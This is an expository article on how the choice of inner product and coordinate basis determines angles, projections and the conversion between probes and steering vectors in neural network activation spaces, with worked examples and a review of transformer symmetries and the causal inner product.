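# How the choice of inner product and basis shapes linear feature directions in neural networks

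## What is a feature direction, and when does it depend on an inner product?

A feature direction is a direction in a neural network's activation space that researchers associate with a concept, such as the language of a text, the gender of a noun or the truth of a statement. An activation is the list of d numbers that the network computes at a given layer for a given input, which we can treat as a vector in a d-dimensional space. In current language models, d is several thousand. The idea that concepts correspond to directions in this space is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts 612 works that used the phrase by December 2025, only five of them from before 2023.

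Researchers often describe feature directions geometrically. They say that two directions are "nearly orthogonal" or "overlap", or they "project out" a direction and look at what remains. These angles, lengths and projections come from an inner product, which takes two vectors x and y and returns the number xᵀMy, where M is a symmetric positive definite matrix. Setting M to the identity matrix gives the ordinary dot product and Euclidean geometry. Most analyses make this choice without saying so, and only some of their conclusions depend on it.

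### From an activation to the next word

The language models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, the residual stream. This vector starts as the token's input embedding, and every layer reads from it and adds its own output to it. At the end the model has to turn the last vector, h, into a prediction. For each token y in its vocabulary it holds an unembedding vector γ_y, and the dot product hᵀγ_y is that token's score. The softmax converts scores into probabilities:

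$$P(y \mid h) = \frac{\exp(h^\top \gamma_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(h^\top \gamma_{y'})}$$

If one compares two tokens, the denominator cancels:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid h)}{P(\text{king} \mid h)} = h^\top(\gamma_{\text{queen}} - \gamma_{\text{king}})$$

The difference between the unembedding vectors for "queen" and "king" acts as a linear function that maps any final activation to the log-odds of "queen" against "king".

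The dot product in the formula always pairs an activation with an unembedding vector. It never compares two activations, so it doesn't define an angle between them. Its presence therefore doesn't show that the model uses the Euclidean inner product.

### Three readings of "linear representation"

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three ideas that researchers had called by the same name.

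In the subspace interpretation, a concept is a line parallel to the differences between many pairs of word vectors. For example, the vector from "man" to "woman" is parallel to the vector from "king" to "queen", and this shared line represents gender.

On the measurement reading, a concept is something a probe can read off the activation. A probe is a linear function, wᵀh, that multiplies each entry of the activation h by a weight and adds up the results. The total should track the concept, for instance the log-odds that the next word will be French. A probe's accuracy depends a good deal on how one defines the concept. Lee and colleagues recount that, in a model trained on moves of the board game Othello, probes for "black stone or white stone" reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99%.

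On the intervention reading, a concept corresponds to a vector that one can add to an activation. For example, replacing the activation h with h + v, where v is a steering vector, should change the output from English to French without changing its other properties.

Park and colleagues connected the three by starting from pairs of words or contexts that differ in only one concept. If the unembedding differences for all such word pairs point the same way, even if their lengths vary, their common direction is a probe for the concept. They regard it as a kind of ideal probe, because a probe fitted to ordinary text also picks up correlations. For example, if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French fitted to that text would also pick up some gender, but the unembedding direction would not. Differences between contexts, such as "She is the monarch of England" minus "He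 is the monarch of England", give steering vectors. The proofs rely on the softmax formula above, so they cover only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues stress. Most steering happens in the middle layers, where these theorems don't apply.

Park and colleagues' condition for a clean steering vector doesn't require an inner product on activations. Applying the French probe to the steering vector for French must give a positive number, and applying the gender probe to it must give zero. Checking this involves only applying probes to a vector, not measuring the angle between two steering vectors.

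### Why a steering vector and a probe are different objects

A steering vector v and a probe w are both stored as arrays of d numbers, but they transform differently when the coordinates change. Suppose we replace every activation h with h′ = Ah, where A is an invertible matrix. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so it becomes Av. The probe must give the same output as before, so w′ᵀAh = wᵀh for every h, which means w′ = A⁻ᵀw (the inverse of A, transposed, times w).

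A small case makes this concrete. Let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which sends an activation (a, b) to (a − b, b). Now take the array (1, 0). As a steering vector it stays (1, 0). As a probe it returns the first coordinate, a, and to go on returning a in the new coordinates it must become (1, 1), since (a − b) + b = a. Mathematicians put steering vectors in a vector space V and probes in its dual space V*, the space of linear functionals on V.

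Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, prove that in two or more dimensions no general recipe can convert a probe into a nonzero vector and give consistent answers in all coordinate systems. The idea of the proof can be seen in two dimensions, using the probe (1, 0) again. The coordinate changes that leave this probe unchanged send each vector (a, b) to (a, ca + kb), for any number c and any nonzero k. Since the probe stays the same, the recipe would have to return a vector that also stays the same under all these changes, and the only such vector is zero.

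An inner product converts between steering vectors and probes. If its matrix is M, the steering vector v corresponds to the probe Mv, and the probe w to the steering vector M⁻¹w. When M is the identity, the two arrays are equal, so the conversion is easy to forget. Rotations also make it easy to miss, because a rotation A satisfies A⁻ᵀ = A, so steering vectors and probes transform the same way. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) say that the standard practice of adding a probe's weights to an activation is a "type mismatch" and is valid only if the geometry is Euclidean.

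Carrying a direction between spaces by the wrong transformation law can make it nearly useless. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, carried directions between three models from different families: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted linear maps between the models' activations on neutral text. A steering vector goes from model 1 to model 2 through the forward map. A probe goes through the transpose of the reverse map, because the probe takes model 1's activation as its input and the reverse map reconstructs that activation. Probes carried into Gemma kept 86–91% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probes under the probe law, but only between −10% and 17% under the steering law. Gemma's steering vectors, carried into the other two models, had 62–81% of the effect of the native ones under the steering law and between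 −13% and 7% under the probe law. For some pairs, though, the wrong law barely hurt a probe. Truthfulness probes carried from Gemma to Qwen kept 87% under the wrong law and 89% under the correct one. The maps are also only approximate, and two models are not one model in two coordinate systems. Still, the spaces that training produces evidently differ by more than rotations, at least sometimes.

The roles come apart inside a single model too. A steering vector often comes from a difference in means: average the activations for true statements, average them for false ones, subtract. Call the result Δμ. A classical probe, Fisher's linear discriminant, is Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the covariance of activations within each class. It discounts directions in which examples of the same class already vary a lot. Sadeghi and Becker studied the directions in between,

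$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

and found that probing worked best at a moderate λ, with steering better further toward Δμ. For truthfulness the best probe, used as a steering vector, had only 21–64% of the effect of Δμ at an equal side effect on neutral text. In Gemma, Δμ itself was almost useless as a probe (a score of 0.596, where 0.5 is chance) and steered the model all the same. Sentiment was less clear-cut, since there the best probe steered about as well as Δμ, an exception that Sadeghi and Becker put down largely to differences between the texts they used for probing and for steering.

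For each λ, the formula uses the inner product (Σ + λI)⁻¹ to convert the vector Δμ into a probe. Without the λI term, the result follows the probe law under every change of coordinates, because the covariance changes along with the activations. With the term, this is no longer true, because I is the Euclidean metric and stays fixed when the coordinates change. But one can rarely omit the term, because Σ has no inverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

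A comparison of 150 probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives an idea of how far apart the arrays can lie. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its "activation pattern", the vector one gets by multiplying the weights by the covariance of the activations, was 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern and the difference in means had a median cosine of 0.99. (These cosines are themselves Euclidean, so the exact figures would change with the metric.)

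### Which operations need an inner product

An operation needs no inner product if, for every invertible change of coordinates A, performing the operation and then changing coordinates gives the same result as changing coordinates first. Yao and colleagues applied this kind of test to many common quantities, and the table below mostly follows their classification.

| Operation | Needs an inner product? | Reason |
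|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | No | Δμ becomes AΔμ |
| Adding a given vector | No | h + v becomes A(h + v) |
| Reading with a given probe | No | wᵀh keeps its value |
| Fitting a probe with no penalty, when the classes overlap | No | The best fit becomes A⁻ᵀw |
| Span, rank, whether one subspace contains another | No | Only linear dependence matters |
| Cosine, angle, orthogonality | Yes, up to overall scale | A can change any angle strictly between 0° and 180° |
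| Orthogonal projection | Yes, up to overall scale | "Orthogonal" presupposes M |
| Principal components | Yes, up to overall scale | They rank unit vectors by variance |
| Fitting a probe with a norm penalty | Yes, including scale | The penalty is the squared length of w |
| Setting steering strength by a norm | Yes, including scale | The strength is a length |

Principal components, the directions along which data vary most, are probably the most familiar example of directions that depend on the inner product. In an analysis of heights and weights, measuring height in millimetres instead of metres changes the leading component. Activations have no natural units to guide this choice of scale.

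Probes need more care than the table suggests, because applying a probe doesn't require an inner product but training one can introduce a dependence on it. When a hyperplane separates the two classes perfectly, unpenalised logistic regression has no best fit, because scaling up the separating weights always lowers the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent then converges toward the direction with the largest margin between the classes. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) specifies that this margin is measured in L2, or Euclidean, distance. Perfect separation is almost always possible when there are fewer labelled examples than dimensions, which is common with language models. So a probe can depend on the Euclidean metric even without a penalty. Soudry and colleagues also showed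 that the convergence is very slow, so a probe from a short training run may be some way off the maximum-margin direction.

Choosing how much of a steering vector to add also usually requires a metric, although adding the vector does not. Yao and colleagues compare two methods that build steering vectors from contrasting prompts. Contrastive Activation Addition rescales its vectors to a common length across behaviours, while Activation Addition leaves them at their original lengths. A coefficient of 2 therefore produces different displacements in the two methods.

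Sometimes a single study mixes operations from both halves of the table. Yao and colleagues give the example of Arditi and colleagues' work on models' refusal of harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues computed one difference in means and used it in two ways. They added it to activations, which requires no inner product. They also rescaled it to unit length and projected it out of the activations, and an orthogonal projection does require an inner product. Both interventions worked, and they report them together as evidence for a single refusal direction, although the two rest on different assumptions.

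### Two vectors and two geometries

Take the vectors u = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1). In the Euclidean metric they are 45 degrees apart. Now measure with

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is a valid inner product because M is symmetric and positive definite. The product of M and v is Mv = (1 − 1, −1 + 2) = (0, 1), so uᵀMv = 1·0 + 0·1 = 0, and u and v are orthogonal under M. Both also have length 1 under M, whereas the Euclidean length of v is √2.

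M equals AᵀA, where A is the matrix from the earlier example that sends u to (1, 0) and v to (0, 1). Lengths and angles measured with M in the old coordinates therefore match those measured with the standard inner product in the new ones. The same construction makes any two linearly independent vectors orthogonal, so two vectors are not special just because some inner product makes them orthogonal. No choice of M can merge two distinct lines or split one line into two.

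The choice matters as soon as someone removes a direction. To remove the u component of v, one subtracts the multiple of u that v "contains", and the inner product determines that multiple:

$$v - \frac{u^\top M v}{u^\top M u}\,u$$

In the Euclidean metric the fraction is 1, so removing u = (1, 0) from v = (1, 1) leaves (0, 1). Under M the fraction is 0, so v is unchanged. The results differ because the removal needs a probe that measures how much u there is in a vector, and the probe depends on the metric. The Euclidean metric turns u into the probe (1, 0), which returns 1 on v, while M turns u into the probe Mu = (1, −1), which returns 0.

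The inner product is a convenient source for such a probe, though not the only one. *LEACE* (2023) showed that the projection that erases a concept while changing the activations least, in the mean-square sense, is generally oblique and depends on the data. Early erasure methods had assumed an orthogonal projection. Erasing a concept determines which directions the projection must send to zero, but not the subspace it projects onto.

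### What it means to say "this direction is the model's honesty"

Lee and colleagues cite a study by Nguyen and Leng that reported linear directions for truthfulness and honesty in three sizes of LLaMA-2. Lee and colleagues argue that any claim to have found a feature direction is well defined only relative to a model, a layer, a definition of the feature and a dataset. Many such claims also depend on the choice of inner product.

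Suppose a team finds that adding a displacement u to a model's activations makes its answers more honest, and that a probe w predicts honest answers on new questions. Both findings hold in any coordinates. But if the team adds the weights of w to the activations as "the honesty direction", it has converted a probe into a vector, and that conversion depends on some inner product M.

Other statements depend more on M. Let u be the steering vector for honesty and v the one for caution, with the numbers from above. An analyst using the Euclidean inner product would conclude that caution is partly honesty, and that removing the honesty leaves (0, 1). An analyst using M would conclude from the same model and vectors that the two traits are entirely separate, so there is nothing to remove. Park and colleagues show that the softmax fits every choice of M equally well, so it cannot by itself determine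 which analyst is right. Defending either conclusion requires a reason to prefer the inner product behind it.

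## Does a trained network determine its own inner product?

Training adjusts a language model's weights so that it gives high probability to the words that come next. Park and colleagues showed that the softmax probabilities are compatible with any inner product, so they alone don't determine which directions are orthogonal. However, their argument allows any invertible linear map of the final activations, and a transformer restricts such maps differently at each place where activations can be read.

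### Same probabilities, different angles

Take an invertible matrix A and a constant vector β. Replace every unembedding vector γ_y by Aγ_y + β and every final activation h by A⁻ᵀh. The new score of token y is

$$(A^{-\top}h)^\top(A\gamma_y + \beta) = h^\top\gamma_y + h^\top A^{-1}\beta$$

The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax and the probabilities don't change. The training loss depends on h and γ_y only through these probabilities, so it is the same for the original and transformed vectors.

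We can see the effect on angles with the matrix used earlier,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose u = (1, 0) is the unembedding difference between "queen" and "king", and v = (1, 1) is the difference between "roi" (French for king) and "king". For the activation h = (2, 1), the log-odds are hᵀu = 2 and hᵀv = 3. After the change of basis, u is still (1, 0), but v is (0, 1) and h is (2, 3). The log-odds are still 2 and 3, but the angle between u and v has increased from 45 to 90 degrees. Gender and language would therefore appear to overlap in the original vectors but not in the transformed ones.

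Applying an invertible matrix A to the activations and A⁻ᵀ to the unembedding vectors leaves the logits unchanged, so the logits don't determine the angles between steering vectors at the last layer.

### How far the angles moved in two small networks

In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) trained a two-layer network on Digits, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and multiplied the hidden activations of the test images by an invertible matrix D. Cain then replaced the final classifier's weights W with WD⁻¹, which undoes the change. All predictions stayed the same, and the scores moved by at most 0.000015, which is rounding error, but the cosine between two images' activations changed by 0.1328 on average.

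Cain also listed each image's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, before and after. The two lists had a mean Jaccard overlap (shared entries divided by distinct entries) of 0.7209. Two lists of ten with this overlap share about 8.4 entries, so about 16% of the neighbours changed, rather than the roughly 28% that Cain infers.

The second network was a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 for five epochs to an accuracy of 68%. Its cosines changed less than the first network's, by 0.0501 on average, and the neighbour overlap was almost the same at 0.7228. Cain then varied the condition number of D, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. At a condition number of 1, D is a rotation and the cosines don't change. At 20, the mean change in cosine was about 0.0805, the overlap fell to about 0.63, and about 37% of images had a different nearest neighbour.

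The predictions stayed the same because WD⁻¹Dh = Wh in any network. The experiments add a measurement of the distortion, but its size depends on the matrices Cain chose. They give no evidence that two training runs would differ by a matrix with a condition number of 20. It is also unclear whether the altered network counts as the same kind of network. Hidden layers usually end in a nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately. In general, no setting of such a layer's own weights produces Dh, so D has to be inserted as an extra step. Cain also notes that neither experiment deals with residual connections or normalisation layers, which might restrict the possible changes. They do restrict them in transformers.

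### What a transformer allows at each reading point

A stricter test permits only changes to weights that the architecture already has. This test is also necessary for the middle layers, because the log-linear link between activations and predictions holds only at the last layer, as *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* emphasises. The table gives the results for each reading point, the place in the network where a researcher reads the activation. "Rotation" here includes reflections.

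| Reading point | Changes that leave all outputs the same | Do Euclidean angles survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, with RMSNorm | One rotation for all layers; overall rescaling | Yes |
| Residual stream, with LayerNorm | As above, plus shifts along the all-ones vector | Only after subtracting each vector's mean |
| Final activation, after the last normalisation layer | A rotation followed by a separate stretch of each coordinate | No |
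| Queries and keys | Any invertible map; fewer with rotary position encoding | No |
| Values | Any invertible map | No |
| Hidden units of a SwiGLU block | Reordering and separate rescaling of units | No |

**The residual stream.** A normalisation layer rescales the residual stream activation before each attention or feed-forward block reads it. In models such as Llama and Qwen, this layer is RMSNorm, which divides the activation by its root mean square, a quantity proportional to its Euclidean length, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. So the network computes a Euclidean length here, which rules out most matrices.

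The matrix A shows why. It leaves the length of (1, 0) at 1 but sends (1, 1), which has length √2, to (0, 1), which has length 1. Suppose we apply A to the stream, let the layer divide by length, and undo A in the next block's weights. The block then receives (1, 0) as before, but (1, 1) arrives √2 times too long. The error depends on the activation, so no fixed change of weights can correct it. Only maps that multiply all lengths by the same factor avoid the problem, and those are the rotations and rescalings.

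Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that rotating the whole residual stream of an RMSNorm transformer leaves its outputs unchanged if the rotation is absorbed into every weight matrix that writes to the stream and its inverse into every matrix that reads from it. All layers must share the rotation because residual connections add their outputs together. Ashkboos and colleagues used this result to compress models by rotating activations onto their principal components and deleting the minor ones. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) likewise narrows the allowed transformations from general invertible matrices to orthogonal ones when its models include normalisation layers.

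A rotation mixes the coordinates, so a separate gain on each coordinate would no longer have the same effect unless one first multiplies the gains into the next weight matrix. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proved that if the gains stay where they are, and no two coordinates have the same gains throughout the network, the only rotations left are those that reorder coordinates and flip their signs. Sweeney found no such matching coordinates in the five public models checked. Angles stay the same under both the full set of rotations and this smaller one. Sweeney also tested permitted relabellings of the coordinates on seven models, and no output score changed by more than 0.00013. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, whose normalisation doesn't allow it, produced a difference of 105.8.

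GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of an activation's coordinates before rescaling. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1), so an arbitrary rotation can change the network's output even when the weights are rotated to match. Ashkboos and colleagues move the mean subtraction into the preceding weights, which turns the model into an RMSNorm network whose output is unchanged by such rotations. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses the same conversion and notes that the rotation can also map the residual stream into a space with more dimensions.

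The conversion removes the all-ones component from everything the blocks write, which changes the angles between activations but not the model's outputs. The outputs of a LayerNorm model therefore don't fix its raw angles. An analyst who compares two steering vectors in GPT-2 should first subtract each vector's mean from its coordinates. Otherwise the cosine partly reflects a component that has no effect on later blocks.

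Park and colleagues' argument doesn't extend to the raw residual stream of an RMSNorm model. Rotations and rescalings preserve Euclidean angles, so two steering vectors at a middle layer have the same cosine in every version of the model that these weight changes can produce. Sweeney notes that the theorem covers only changes of this form, not every pair of networks with the same outputs. Still, the claim that training leaves the geometry entirely undetermined is too strong for the residual stream, where most steering happens.

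But a cosine can be well defined without measuring any relation between concepts. RMSNorm uses the length of a whole activation, not the angle between the directions for, say, honesty and caution. Rotation also preserves angles under other inner products. For example, let Σ be the covariance of the activations over some set of texts. Under a rotation Q it becomes QΣQᵀ, so the inner product given by Σ⁻¹ assigns the same angles before and after, as the Euclidean one does. Two directions can be orthogonal under one of these inner products but not the other, and the architecture gives no reason to prefer either inner product.

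The situation is different once the final activation has passed through the last normalisation layer, where Park and colleagues' theorems apply. Doubling one gain in that layer and halving the matching coordinate of every unembedding vector leaves each score the same, but it changes the angles between vectors because it rescales one axis and not the others.

Together with the rotations, these stretches produce every possible inner product, because any invertible matrix is a rotation, followed by a stretch along the coordinate axes, followed by another rotation. To get the angles that such a matrix would give, we can multiply all gains into the neighbouring weights, rotate the residual stream by the first rotation, set the last layer's gains to the required stretches and divide the unembedding coordinates by the same numbers. We can omit the second rotation because it changes no angles. So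 the original argument holds in full even with normalisation, provided the model stores its input embeddings and unembedding vectors separately. If they are the same vectors, stretching them changes the input as well.

An attention head computes a query vector q for one token and a key vector k for another, and the dot product qᵀk determines how much attention the first token pays to the second. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix Λ and all keys by Λ⁻ᵀ leaves every qᵀk the same but can change the angle between two keys. Yao and colleagues conclude that this angle is not a property of the function the model computes. They add that the change does not affect the residual stream, so it is not a reason to avoid measuring angles there.

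Most current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. Λ must be compatible with all these rotations. Yao and colleagues show that, when each pair rotates at its own frequency, Λ can only rotate and rescale each pair separately. In a head with 128 dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters in Λ from 16,384 to 128. *GaugeQuant* (2026) counts only the rotations, one angle per pair, and describes them as too few to be useful for compression. The rescalings matter for the geometry because they can enlarge one pair while leaving another the same, so the angles between keys can still change.

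This can affect what a model does when someone builds a tool on those angles. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity. Two sets of weights that compute the same function could lead it to discard different tokens. They suggest a distance that avoids this. Let δ be the difference between two keys. The squared distance is the average, over the queries q, of the squared dot product of q and δ:

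$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q^\top\delta)^2\big] = \delta^\top\Omega\,\delta$$

Let Ω be the average of qqᵀ over the queries q in a set of texts. For two keys k and k′, (k − k′)ᵀΩ(k − k′) is the average squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other. Multiplying the queries by Λ changes Ω to ΛΩΛᵀ, which cancels the accompanying change in the keys. The queries thus supply an inner product for the keys, but it depends on the texts used.

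Engineers sometimes remove the attention heads whose weights have the smallest gradients, on the theory that those heads matter least. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) multiplied the query weights of each head in a sentiment classifier by some number and divided its key weights by the same number. This changed the gradients but not the predictions. Ranking the heads before and after the change gave two lists of 22 heads to remove, which differed in four heads. The classifier's accuracy was 94.84% after removing the heads on one list and 50.92% after removing those on the other.

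**Values and hidden units.** A head also computes value vectors, averages them using the attention weights and passes the average through an output matrix. These steps are linear, so the output matrix can undo any invertible map on the values. Heads that share one set of values, as in many recent models, must also share the map. In a SwiGLU feed-forward block, each hidden unit multiplies a gate by a linear "up" value. Kim notes that scaling the up value and dividing the unit's outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the block's output unchanged. This rescaling doesn't mix the units, but it changes the angles between vectors of hidden activations.

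### What weight decay adds

The argument so far is based only on the model's outputs. But training usually includes weight decay, which penalises the squared size of the weights and so can favour one network over another with identical outputs.

The effect is easiest to see in recommender systems. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studied models that predict which items a user will like from a product of two matrices, one containing an embedding for each user and the other an embedding for each item. Multiplying a column of the user matrix by a number c and dividing the matching column of the item matrix by c leaves every prediction unchanged. If the training penalty applies to the product of the matrices, it stays the same too. For embeddings with as many dimensions as there are items, the paper found a choice of scalings that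 gives every item a cosine of zero with every other item. Other choices gave quite different similarities for the same predictions.

If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, as weight decay does, this freedom disappears. Let a and b be the squared sizes of the two columns. After rescaling, the penalty on them is

$$c^2 a + \frac{b}{c^2}$$

which has a single minimum, at c⁴ = b/a, where the two columns are the same size. Steck and colleagues show that the solution is then unique up to rotation, so the cosines are unique too.

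The same reasoning applies to queries and keys. With equal weight decay on both projections, the penalty is lowest when they are balanced, and only rotations keep it at that minimum. Kim measured the overall sizes of such paired weights in eight public models and found that multiplying by factors between 0.837 and 1.077 would balance them. Kim presents the imbalance as evidence that the coordinates are already arbitrary. But the factors are close to 1, which is roughly what weight decay would produce, though this could also be left over from a balanced initialization. Comparing overall sizes also can't detect a shear like A.

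So weight decay can select an inner product even when the network's outputs don't determine one. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the selected inner product is meaningful, even for their simple models. It depends on measuring the size of the weights with the Euclidean norm. A penalty that counted some coordinates more heavily would select a different inner product, even though the same predictions would be available. Steck and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in deep networks, because different layers may have different kinds of regularisation, each with its own effect on the scaling.

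Bouhsine (2026, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*) replies that the problem comes from the training objective, not from cosines. Training that forces every embedding to have length 1 removes the freedom to stretch coordinates, because stretching would break that constraint. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the stretch has already changed their directions.

Bouhsine's proof that unit length fixes the angles between items needs an extra condition. If four items are at (±1, ±1)/√2, multiplying the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 keeps all their lengths at 1 but changes the angle between (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 from 90 to 60 degrees. This can't happen with many items in varied positions, so the conclusion should hold in practice. It also fits what we saw in transformers. RMSNorm normalises the residual stream during training, and the angles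 in the residual stream are fixed up to rotation. Nothing forces the unembedding vectors to have length 1, and the angles between them are not fixed in this way.

### What a claim about a direction has to state

Since the permitted changes depend on the reading point, "these directions are orthogonal" can be a fact about the model's function in one place and an accident of its weights in another. Yao and colleagues propose that every claim about a representation should state four things:

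- the equivalence group, which is the set of coordinate changes that the researcher regards as mere redescription
- the object, such as a steering vector, a probe, a line or a subspace
- the procedure that produces the object
- the predicate, which is the property that the claim ascribes to the object

They impose two conditions. First, the procedure must be consistent, meaning that it passes the test used for the earlier table of operations and the predicate keeps its truth value when the coordinates change. Second, the group must include every coordinate change that the architecture permits at that reading point, so a researcher may choose a larger group but not a smaller one.

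Suppose we compute steering vectors for honesty and caution as differences in mean activations and claim that they are orthogonal. Under any invertible linear change of basis, the steering vectors transform in the same way as the activations, but only rotations and uniform rescalings preserve orthogonality in general. The architecture allows no other changes of basis in the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, so the claim's truth there doesn't depend on which allowed basis we use. In an attention head's key space, the architecture also allows changes that make orthogonal vectors oblique, so the same claim about two directions could be true in one allowed basis and false in another.

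Choosing a small enough group always satisfies the first condition, so Yao and colleagues measure the strength of a claim by the largest group under which it holds. Their audit, the source for the earlier table, sorts common quantities this way and also covers methods for comparing networks. Canonical correlation analysis compares two sets of activations by finding their most correlated linear combinations, and its results are unchanged by any invertible map. Nearest-neighbour agreement is unchanged by rotations and rescalings, while distances are unchanged only by rotations and shifts.

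SVCCA, another method for comparing networks, discards the directions with little variance before applying canonical correlation. Which directions these are depends on the inner product, and canonical correlation can't remove that dependence afterward.

One of Cain's recommendations is to use quantities that are unchanged by every invertible map. A result by Kornblith and colleagues, which Yao and colleagues mention, limits how useful such quantities are for comparing networks. If a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are sample inputs, and the activations are linearly independent, then some invertible map turns any such set of activations into any other. A similarity measure that is unchanged by every invertible map will then rate all networks as equally similar.

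Yao and colleagues consider the objection that their scheme only renames familiar assumptions, since Park and colleagues, for example, already state which inner product they use. They answer that naming the geometry makes a vague disagreement specific, so that it concerns which inner product makes the directions orthogonal and why.

A more serious objection is that training produces one particular set of weights. People run and study those weights, so their geometry is a fact about something real, even if other weights could compute the same function. Yao and colleagues accept this, but conclude that the claim is only about these weights and the training procedure that produced them. A more general claim would require showing that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs, which they say researchers rarely do.

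This reply seems right. Suppose two copies of a model give identical outputs, but the directions for honesty and caution overlap in only one of them. The overlap can't explain any difference in behavior between the copies, because they behave identically. Such copies exist in practice. Kim notes that common compression methods first rescale or rotate a model's internal coordinates in a way that leaves its outputs unchanged. A measurement made on the compressed model may therefore depend on choices that an engineer made for speed.

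The evidence on whether separately trained networks agree on the angles between features is indirect. Sweeney found that models fine-tuned from the same base model kept 96–100% of their coordinates in place. Between models from separate pretraining runs, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, only 0.5–3.1% of coordinates had a stable partner, and the matches predicted new activations worse than a simple average would. But Sweeney's matching allowed only reordering and sign flips, so two models that differed by a general rotation would fail it even if they agreed on every angle. Sadeghi and Becker's transfers between model families suggest differences that go beyond rotation, but those models also differ in architecture and training data. A direct test would train one architecture several times from different seeds and check whether the angle between two features, such as honesty and caution, is the same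 each time.

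## How does the causal inner product select a geometry?

The softmax at the last layer is equally consistent with every inner product, so measuring angles there requires another reason to choose one. Park and colleagues base their choice on concepts that can vary freely in language. For example, a writer can switch from English to French without changing whether the text is about a man or a woman, and vice versa. They propose an inner product under which the directions for such concepts are orthogonal, and call it a causal inner product. With one assumption about the vocabulary, they express it as a matrix that can be computed from a model's weights.

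### Concepts as pairs of words

Park and colleagues treat a concept as a variable that depends on the context and affects the next word. They consider only concepts with two values, such as male and female, and assume that the word determines the value, so "king" always counts as male. They can then specify a concept with pairs of words that differ only in that value, such as ("king", "queen") and ("actor", "actress"). The order within the pairs gives the concept a sign.

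Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values has a possible output. Gender and English-to-French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because one combination would require a word that is both French and Russian. Deciding whether two concepts are separable therefore requires a judgement about language rather than a measurement of the model.

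### From word pairs to probes and steering vectors

A concept W has an unembedding direction γ_W if, for every one of its word pairs, the difference between the two unembedding vectors is a positive multiple of γ_W. Such a direction serves as a probe, because the softmax formula gives, for any final activation h,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{second word}\mid h)}{P(\text{first word}\mid h)} = \alpha\, h^\top\gamma_W$$

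where α is a positive number that can differ from pair to pair. In the running example, the step from "king" to "queen" is u = (1, 0), and the step from "king" to "roi" is v = (1, 1). The definition fixes no length for γ_W, which becomes important later.

Park and colleagues define steering vectors using pairs of contexts with final activations h₀ and h₁. The second context must make the target value of W more likely and, with W held fixed, leave the probabilities of every separable concept Z unchanged. If all such differences h₁ − h₀ are positive multiples of one vector s_W, then s_W is the steering direction for W.

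Applying the log-odds formula to both contexts and subtracting shows what this requires. The log-odds for a Z pair change by α(h₁ − h₀)ᵀγ_Z, and this change has to be zero. The log-odds for a W pair have to rise. These are the earlier conditions on a clean steering vector:

$$s_W^\top\gamma_W > 0, \qquad s_W^\top\gamma_Z = 0 \ \text{ for every } Z \text{ separable from } W$$

Adding a multiple of s_W to any activation then shifts the log-odds between "king" and "queen" but not those between "king" and "roi". In the example, the steering direction for gender must have a dot product of zero with v = (1, 1) and a positive dot product with u, so it is (1, −1) or a positive multiple of that vector. The steering direction for language must have a dot product of zero with u, so it is (0, 1).

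The guarantee covers log-odds within word pairs, not probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a context gives "king", "queen" and "throne" a probability of one third each, and a steering vector raises the score of "queen" by ln 4 without changing the other two scores. The odds of "throne" against "king" are still even, but the probability of "throne" has fallen from 1/3 to 1/6. Park and colleagues raise this limitation of the earlier approach in their later paper on softmax geometry, and judge steering by the whole probability distribution instead.

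### An inner product that turns probes into steering vectors

The formal definition asks for a symmetric positive definite matrix M with

$$\gamma_W^\top M\gamma_Z = 0$$

for every pair of causally separable concepts. Park and colleagues prove that any such M converts the unembedding direction of a concept into its steering direction:

$$s_W = M\gamma_W \quad \text{(up to a positive factor)}$$

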